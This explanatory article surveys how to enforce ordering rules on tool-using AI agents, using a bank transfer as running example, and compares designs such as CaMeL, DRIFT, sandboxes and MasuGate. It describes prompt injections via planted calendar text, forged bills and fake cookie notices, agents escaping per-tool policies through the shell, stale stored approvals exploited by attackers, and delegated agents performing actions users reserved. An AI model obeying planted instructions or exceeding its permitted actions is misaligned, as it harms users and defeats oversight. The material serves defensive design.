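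A receipt can prove that a step happened, but not that one didn't. The agent can't use one to show that it hasn't read an account, so receipts don't enforce forbidden successors or combinations. They don't enforce obligations either. They also rule out tasks whose details are unknown at approval. For "pay whatever the final bill comes to", the bank would have to approve a maximum.

### Planning before reading untrusted text

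In all these designs, somebody has written down the order, but a request such as "pay this month's bills and tell my accountant" comes with no written order, so the agent must work out the steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a general principle for this case: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. One way to follow this principle is to have the agent commit to a list of calls before it reads anything from outsiders.

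In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to write to the boss's address. Because these calls are already planned, an instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient. Likewise, a stranger's reference line at the bank couldn't add a payment.

A fixed plan can still be a bad one. If the model plans to execute transfer 17 before approving it, the program will pay too early. But the bank can check all the steps of a fixed plan before the first one runs. It could reject any plan that has a payment before its approval, or a payment but no message to the customer. A monitor that judges one call at a time can't enforce the second rule. The check isn't a complete guarantee, since the message can still fail to arrive.

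A fixed plan also leaves the tools' arguments open to manipulation. In the calendar example, the planted text can still change the content of the e-mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to one command for finding files and one for moving them. A planted instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive without changing the plan. If the bank's agent takes an account number from a bill, a forged bill can redirect the money even though every step is in the right order. The plan does not protect against a hostile customer either, because it is based on the customer's request.

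An agent that must plan its actions in advance cannot do tasks in which later steps depend on what it finds. When answering questions from a database, for instance, it cannot look at the first results and decide to run another query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect few such problems for an e-mail and calendar assistant, because untrusted messages should rarely decide which actions it takes.

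### CaMeL

A plan is more flexible if it is a program with conditions. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request and never reads outside data. A second model without tools, like the one in Fides, processes that data when the program calls it. For a customer who wants to pay the rent unless last month's payment bounced, the program might be:

```
history = check_account(customer)
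bounced = reader("Did last month's rent bounce? Yes or no", history)
if bounced == "no":
    if approve_transfer(17):
        execute_transfer(17)
```

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means untrusted data can't manipulate the calls' arguments or the values the conditions test. Separating the two models guarantees only control-flow integrity. A planted reference line can't add a payment to the program above, but it might change the value of `bounced`.

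CaMeL protects the data flow with an interpreter that tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call, much as labels do. For example, it could refuse a transfer if the payee's account number came from a stranger's text.

Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports comparable performance on AgentDojo, with nearly all attacks eliminated. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, found a large drop with OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini. Under attack, the agent completed 48.3% of its tasks without a defence and 35.4% with CaMeL, which blocked every attack but used about seven times as many tokens. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the agent completed no tasks with CaMeL. Li and colleagues were presenting a competing system, but their choice of model probably matters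 more, because writing a whole program in advance is hard for a small model.

Foerster and colleagues found support for that explanation when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where the planner has to foresee every pop-up and failed click. The average program contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The best of nine planning models completed 12 of 17 tasks, and the choice of planner affected the results far more than the choice of screen-reading model. Stronger planners should therefore help CaMeL complete more tasks.

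CaMeL reportedly kept up to 57% of the performance of large models. That figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. The lower figure is more relevant to a bank, which can't make five attempts at a payment and keep the best one.

The study also shows how an attacker can exploit the conditions. The planner's programs routinely looked for a cookie notice and clicked it away, so an advertisement disguised as one led the agent to click through to the attacker's website, although the program contained no instruction to go there. Extra checks by other models didn't reliably prevent this. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. The bank could apply these policies because a tool like *execute transfer* does have a fixed meaning.

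### Plans that the agent can revise

DRIFT keeps the initial plan but lets the agent depart from it. Before the agent reads outside data, a planner lists the expected calls in order, with a checklist of arguments for each. If the agent then proposes a different call, DRIFT allows it if it only reads data. If the call changes data or affects someone outside, a model checks whether it fits the user's original request, and DRIFT asks the user if it doesn't. Another model removes suspicious instructions from the tools' results.

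Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan with revisions | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Revisions and removal of instructions | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan made the agent fail about a third of the ordinary tasks, and allowing revisions to the plan recovered most of them. Most of the failures were in tasks of three or more steps. The bank's transfer has five steps, but their order is known in advance, so a fixed plan would probably cause fewer failures there than these averages suggest.

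DRIFT's revisions are less suitable for enforcing the bank's own rules, because DRIFT protects the customer's intentions. If the agent tries to execute transfer 17 before approval, the call departs from the plan, so the model checks whether it fits the customer's request. The customer asked for the payment, so DRIFT could allow the transfer even though the bank requires approval first.

The low attack rates may also understate the risk, because they come from a fixed set of planted instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that keeps rewriting its planted text and observes only which versions succeed. One filter that had stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini let 28.0% of the rewritten attacks through. Some of the designs that restrict an agent's actions still gave real protection, but most of the ten defences either let attacks through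 or prevented a lot of useful work.

Attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked, without naming an action. Planning first helps least with these tasks because a planner can't list their steps before reading the document.

### Which design for which rule

| Design | Prerequisites, including an unchanged amount | Forbidden successors and combinations | Limits on count | Obligations | Data-flow rules |
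|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a record of past runs | Yes, if it resumes after a crash | Yes, if each model call receives only the data it needs |
| Tools by stage | Yes, with a stage for each transfer | Yes | Yes | Partly, by offering no other tool | No |
| One merged tool | Yes, within the tool | Only within the tool | With a record of past payments | Yes, within the tool | Only within the tool |
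| Check inside the tool | Yes | Only if one system records both actions | Yes | No | No |
| Receipt | Yes, if it includes the amount | No | With a record of past payments | No | Only for the recipient and content it names |
| Plan before reading | If a program checks the plan | If a program checks the plan | If a program checks the plan | If a program checks the plan | With labels, as in CaMeL |

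The bank should begin with the check inside *execute transfer*, because it covers every caller and blocks almost no legitimate work. If another system grants the approvals, receipts can serve the same purpose. Next, the bank should merge the calls that always run together, which leaves the agent free to handle the rest of the conversation. If every request turns out to follow the same path, the bank can put the whole job into ordinary code.

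Stages are worth the extra design work when customers need to make decisions between steps. Planning before reading is the last choice because it rules out more useful work than the other designs, but it suits requests whose steps vary and whose data comes from strangers. If the agent can write freely to the landlord, none of these designs guarantees that the note doesn't reveal the balance, so the bank still needs a monitor or labels.

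## What a sequence check needs in order to hold

A bank might put the four-state monitor in front of transfer 17 to stop the agent from paying without approval. The monitor is proven to allow a call only if the trace still obeys the written rules. The bank cares about where money actually goes and what it meant by the rules, but the proof covers only the recorded calls and the rules as written. The bank therefore needs five further premises to conclude that the agent can't pay without approval. If one is false, the monitor may let a violation through while the bank believes it is safe, or it may refuse legitimate work.

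| Premise | Error that gives false confidence | Error that causes needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor receives every consequential action | A script makes a payment that the monitor never records | The guardrail refuses every script because it can't tell what the script does |
| Each tool's label matches its effects | The label omits something the tool does | The label lists something the tool never does |
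| The facts behind a decision still hold when the action happens | Two agents both spend the last of a budget | The guardrail rejects a payment over a change that makes no difference to it |
| The record lasts as long as the risk | A new session starts with old data and an empty record | An agent that has once read an account may never write to an outsider again |
| The written rules say what the bank meant | A rule omits a condition | A rule forbids something harmless |

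Needless refusals usually come to light quickly, because customers complain. False confidence can last until the bank loses money.

### Actions hidden inside one call

Complete mediation is hardest to achieve when one of the tools runs code. If a log-sorting script also sends a payment order, the monitor records only the call that runs the script. The trace still satisfies "execute only after approval", because it contains no call to *execute transfer*.

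NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a check on tool calls can inspect a command before it starts but cannot control the programs that the command launches. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, a shell command escaped a policy that applied only to the agent's other tools. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could print the same file from the shell. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) likewise found that three coding agents enforced their limits separately for each tool, so an agent could carry out a blocked action through the shell.

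Filtering the text of commands isn't a reliable remedy. In 52 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the filter failed because it checked a command's wording and not its effect. A filter that blocks the deletion command `rm` won't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a guardrail that rewrites disguised commands in plain form before checking them, but the paper still lists "side-effects are observable as structured actions" among its assumptions.

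The better repair is to limit what the running programs can reach. NVIDIA considers three limits mandatory for coding agents:

- no network connections except to known, safe addresses;
- no writing to files outside the agent's working folder;
- no writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The last limit protects the guardrail itself, because those files can contain the lists of permitted commands. At the bank, the operating system would stop the log-sorting script from connecting to the payment system. The monitor still couldn't check the order of steps inside the script, but none of those steps could move money.

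These limits can also block useful work. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports in which a sandbox, a restricted area for running programs, didn't suit the job. Some sandboxes stopped developers from testing or building their software. The agent's program then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. According to Sankar and colleagues, LeanGuard stops calls whose effects it can't determine, such as shell commands, to avoid giving false assurance. That default is sensible for a bank but would make a coding agent nearly useless.

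Another approach is to run the command and judge what it did. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs each command in a sandbox, gives a report of its effects to a separate model, and undoes the command if the model rejects it. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. This approach works for files, but restoring them can't undo a payment or a password leak, so the network limit is still necessary.

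### Labels that leave something out

A monitor applies its rules to labels, such as *read* or *send outside*. Suppose the supplier of *check account* adds a feature that reports every query to an outside analytics firm. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so the monitor still labels the call *read*. The bank's rule against writing to outsiders after an account check can't prevent this leak, because the account check itself sends the data.

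The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Suppliers write the tool descriptions, and nothing in the standard checks them against the code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 19,200 tools with their descriptions and found mismatches in 9.93%, or about 1,900. They illustrate the problem with a weather tool that also stores the user's query and sends it to an analytics service.

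Not all 1,900 mismatches would defeat a sequence check. Many descriptions listed functions the tools lacked, such as searching cloud files when a tool searches only local ones. That may make a task fail, but it doesn't hide an action from the monitor. Some mismatches may also be false alarms, because a language model made the comparisons. Still, a company that copies its labels from suppliers' descriptions should expect some of them to be wrong, and ChainCaps' results with carelessly written descriptions show how much protection it can lose as a result.

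The two kinds of error have different consequences. If $A$ is the set of effects a tool can have and $L$ is the set on its label, a sequence check is safe only if

$$A \subseteq L$$

The check can let a violation through if an effect is missing from $L$, but an extra effect can only block permitted work. Zhou and Zhang propose giving every tool an effect contract that lists the resources it may use, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. Someone has to revise the contract whenever the tool changes. Their survey includes ETDI, in which suppliers sign each version of a tool's definition. The bank can then tie its labels to a version it has examined, but a signature proves only who wrote the definition, not that it is accurate.

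If the bank can't inspect a tool's code, it can confine the process that runs the tool. An account tool that can connect only to the bank's own database can't send data to an analytics firm, regardless of its label.

### Two agents and one budget

Even with complete records and accurate labels, a monitor can allow two calls that together break a limit. Muruaga's theorem about forbidden pairs rules this out by assuming the monitor admits calls one at a time. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, study what happens when the monitor doesn't. In their main example, a team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each request a payment of 1 credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's.

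| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check reads 9, and 9 + 1 is within the limit, so it allows the payment | | 9 |
| 2 | | The check also reads 9 and allows the payment | 9 |
| 3 | Pays 1 credit | | 10 |
| 4 | | Pays 1 credit | 11 |

Both decisions were correct when the check made them. Peng and Wu call this failure stale authorisation, which means acting on a decision after the facts behind it have changed. Preventing two agents from changing the same account at once doesn't help, because the payments come from different accounts and conflict only because they share a budget.

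The problem is worse if each agent has its own monitor, because neither monitor's record includes the other agent's payments. Giving each agent a separate allowance can also fail. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and whose agent passes the job to two purchasing agents. Each is allowed to buy one item, and together they buy two.

Peng and Wu require that the outcome be the same as if the operations had happened one after another, with each decision based on the state immediately before it. Let $S_i$ be the state before operation $i$, $d_i$ the decision, and $E_i$ the change that the operation makes if the policy allows it. Then

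$$S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E_i(S_i) & \text{if } d_i = \text{allow} \\ S_i & \text{if } d_i = \text{deny} \end{cases}$$

Whichever agent goes first, the other's decision is now based on 10 credits spent, and the answer is no because 10 + 1 exceeds the limit.

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, enforces this as follows:

1. It works out which shared facts the rule reads and the payment changes. Here both involve the team's budget.
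2. It locks those facts, so other operations that need them have to wait.
3. It reads their current values and applies the rule.
4. If the rule allows the payment, it makes the payment and updates the budget in one database transaction, which either completes or has no effect.
5. It releases the lock.

Payments from other teams' budgets can continue in the meantime.

In one test, 256 payments competed for a budget with room for 50. Without locks, an average of 79 went through. When the Cedar policy engine received the amount spent as part of each request, the average was 81, because Cedar applied the rule correctly but to out-of-date figures. MasuGate let exactly 50 through.

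Locking slows a system little if it covers only what the rule depends on. In a test with 16 budgets, MasuGate completed 88.9 payments a second when payments involved no extra work, 13% fewer than with a single lock on the whole system. When each payment took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86.4 a second, compared with 52.7 under the single lock, which made unrelated payments wait for each other.

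Waiting for a person's approval can lengthen the time between decision and payment from milliseconds to hours. MasuGate can check the budget again after the manager approves a payment. This is safe, but in Peng and Wu's test a competing payment always took the money first, so every approval was wasted. MasuGate can also reserve the money while the manager decides and refuse the competing payment immediately. In the test, this preserved every approval. But with 64 teams, only 12.4% of unrelated payments finished during a one-second wait for approval, compared with 18.0% when MasuGate checked the budget again instead.

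Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing department, using scripts instead of language models. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of controls for agents, completed an average of 71.6 purchases, but 12.6 of them relied on outdated decisions. MasuGate completed an average of 70.6, all valid. The toolkit's own daily spending limit held in every run because the toolkit checks and charges the amount in one step. The errors involved team budgets and stock, which a separate database updated after the toolkit's decision.

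MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every change to the budget goes through MasuGate, so an employee who edits the database directly can invalidate it. The guarantee also doesn't cover outside services that can't join the database transaction, such as another bank. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money before contacting such a service and settling the reservation once the result is known, but they leave the design to future work.

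A guardrail can also block an action over a change that doesn't matter. If the team had spent 5 credits when the check ran and 6 by the time of payment, a 1-credit payment would still be within the budget. A guardrail that blocks the payment whenever the figure has changed does so needlessly here. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes a system, ATR, that distinguishes such harmless changes from ones that affect the decision.

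### Data that outlive the session

A monitor that resets its record for each session can miss a leak that spans two sessions. For example, the agent might save a balance in its notes on Monday and send it to an outsider on Tuesday.

If the monitor instead kept its record forever, an agent that had once checked an account could never write to an outsider again. Storing the restriction with the note is better, because the restriction then applies only in sessions where the agent reads that note. GAAP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, so it can also factor in earlier sessions.

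### Approvals that outlive their purpose

A record of approvals can last too long, a problem Surapani and colleagues call authorisation decay. An agent's credential may still be valid after its task is finished, and a call that was acceptable as the first step of a task may not be acceptable as the fiftieth.

In *When Consent Outlives Context* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how much old approvals help an attacker. They first examined how eight coding agents store a user's approval. Goose, for example, records only the tool's name, while OpenCode records the exact command. They then simulated storage rules like these on AgentDojo with 508 attacks and six models. Each attack ran once with no stored approvals and again after up to 64 ordinary tasks in which the user had approved legitimate actions. An attack counted as successful only if it did its harm without a new request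 for approval.

With no stored approvals, no attack succeeded. After 64 tasks, the results for the four most affected models depended on what a stored approval covered:

| A stored approval covers | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of the tool | 27.9% | 35.1% | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| A limited group of resources | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
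| One exact resource | 2.9% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| The current task only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other two models, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5, rarely attempted the harmful action, and attacks on them succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Attacks on the rest succeeded more often after more tasks because of the stored approvals, not because the models' behaviour changed. GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action in 36.8% of cases at the start and 40.8% after 64 tasks, but the share of its attempts that went ahead without a new approval request rose from zero to 99.5%.

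Even an approval for one exact command can be too broad, because the command may do something different later. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose by keeping an approved command the same while changing the files or settings it relied on. Across 55 cases, stored approvals raised the attackers' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

When each approval was limited to the current task, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but users then have to approve the same routine action again in the next task. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests cause fatigue. NVIDIA still wants a new approval every time an action would break the sandbox's limits, and considers "allow-once / run-many" inadequate. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a stricter design, ADR 0030, which checks a one-time approval for a specific action and uses it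 up in the same step.

The bank should use one-time approvals for payments, because a mistake costs money and the customer is already involved. An approval to read the bank's opening hours can safely last all year.

### Limits lost between agents

An agent that hands part of a job to another agent may pass on the goal without the user's limits. In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 600 ordinary office tasks with no attacker. In each task, the user asked for some work but reserved certain actions. For example, the agents might have to prepare a batch of supplier payments but issue none until the user approved.

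A single agent performed a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and agents working as equals did so in 0.7%. When supervisors delegated work to other agents, the figure was 11.7%, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff. But companies have a reason to use supervisors, because these teams completed 97.1% of the tasks, while the others completed about 86%.

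Testing each model separately doesn't reveal how often a team that combines them will perform reserved actions. In supervised teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents performed reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks. With the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in every role, the average was about 9.4%. With Sol in charge and Nano doing the work, the rate was 24.9%. Sol often left out the user's limit when it handed over the task. Other copies of Sol usually held back anyway, but Nano often performed the reserved action.

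Xu and colleagues compared two repairs. One keeps a policy derived from the user's original request outside the team and checks every call against it. This reduced reserved actions for every combination of models but didn't eliminate them, and it blocked at most 3.5% of the calls the tasks required. The other repair passes the policy from agent to agent, and each agent may narrow it but not widen it. No reserved actions got through, but the agents narrowed the policy so much that it blocked up to 54.5% of required calls and lowered task completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points.

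The first repair is more useful, although a separate model has to derive the policy from the request, which it can misread. The second repair did poorly, but restrictions can still be passed on with the work. In Muruaga's system, the next agent receives the record and the restrictions unchanged, so no model has a chance to narrow them.

### Approvals that another agent can influence

Agents can also influence each other without handing over any work. Suppose one of the bank's agents prepares transfers and writes case notes, and another reads the notes and approves the transfers. If the first agent writes a misleading note, the second may approve a transfer it should have refused. The trace then shows an approval followed by a transfer, which is the correct order, but the approval wasn't independent.

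Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such arrangements before anyone switches the agents on. The method draws an arrow from agent $U$ to agent $V$ if $U$ can write something that $V$ reads, or if they can exchange messages, and if their permissions span a large enough part of the company. The distance between two permissions $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a, b) = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

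$D$ is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0. $F$ is between 1 and 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. For two agents that share a file, the method takes the largest distance between anything $U$ can write and anything $V$ can read. It draws the arrow if this distance is at least $\theta$, a threshold the company chooses.

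The method reports possible collusion in three situations, where influence may pass through other agents on the way:

- an agent that approves access can influence the agent that receives it;
- the agent that receives access can influence the one that approves it;
- influence connects areas that the company wants to keep separate.

The bank's case notes belong to the second situation, but the method could still miss them. In Parisel's worked example, the threshold is 0.219, the distance between sensitive resources in finance and engineering. If both of the bank's agents have permissions only within one department at depth 3, the largest possible distance is $2 \times 2^{-7}$, or about 0.016, so the method draws no arrow. The bank would need a much lower threshold, which would also flag many harmless pairs.

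Parisel presents the method as a cautious first screen. An arrow means that influence is possible, not that any data has passed along it. The method has not been tested on real companies. Even without the formula, the bank should list everything its approving agent reads and make sure that the preparing agent can't write any of it except the request itself.

### Rules that don't say what the bank meant

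The bank's rule forbids executing a transfer if the amount has changed since approval. If the bank then adds a *change payee* tool, the agent can get approval to send $400 to the landlord, change the payee and send the money to a stranger. The monitor would allow this even though it enforces the rule perfectly, because the rule doesn't cover the payee.

*PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes the policy an organisation has specified from the one it requires. If $\pi_{\text{spec}}$ and $\pi_{\text{req}}$ are the decisions the two policies give, there is a gap when

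$$\pi_{\text{spec}}(s, a) \neq \pi_{\text{req}}(s, a)$$

for at least one state $s$ and action $a$. If the specified policy allows an action that the required one forbids, the bank has false confidence. The opposite disagreement causes a needless refusal. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that no enforcement system can recover a condition that its policy leaves out. LeanGuard's rules had such gaps too, as the judging model's flags showed.

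Having a model translate a written policy into formal rules saves work but can introduce errors. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the model may drop a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the text doesn't support. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) adds that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules, and recommends human oversight when the stakes are high. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that translates policies automatically and checks calls using only tool results and what the user has written, not the model's own claims. This keeps the model's false claims out of the check, but it doesn't correct a mistranslated rule.

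Palumbo and colleagues suggest that companies look for gaps in their rules by checking that every relevant requirement in the written policy has at least one formal rule. This would reveal a missing rule about payees if the policy mentions them, but wouldn't show whether an existing rule is right. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends scenarios written by independent people, and mutation tests, in which developers damage a rule to see whether any test fails. If the bank deletes the condition about changed amounts and every test still passes, no test covers the altered-amount trace. *ToolGuardian* warns that passing such tests doesn't prove that the rules cover every possible tool and workflow.

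The same tests should include legitimate requests, because some rules are too strict. The bank's monitor cancels an approval after any change of amount, even if the agent raises the sum to $500 and immediately restores the approved $400. Comparing the final sum with the approved one would allow this $400 payment and still stop the $900 one. LeanGuard's limit of one modification per shop order was also stricter than the shop's own policy.

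Other harms can occur even when every step is in the right order. Suppose a fraudster poses as the customer's landlord and sends the customer a new account number. The customer asks for the payment, and the agent verifies the customer, checks the account, obtains approval, executes the transfer and sends a truthful confirmation. An honest payment has the same sequence of calls, so no rule about their order can distinguish the two. Such a rule also cannot stop a confirmation that states the wrong amount. To detect the fraud, the bank needs evidence about the payee, such as whether the name matches the account. To prevent the false confirmation, it can have ordinary code fill in the amount from the payment record.
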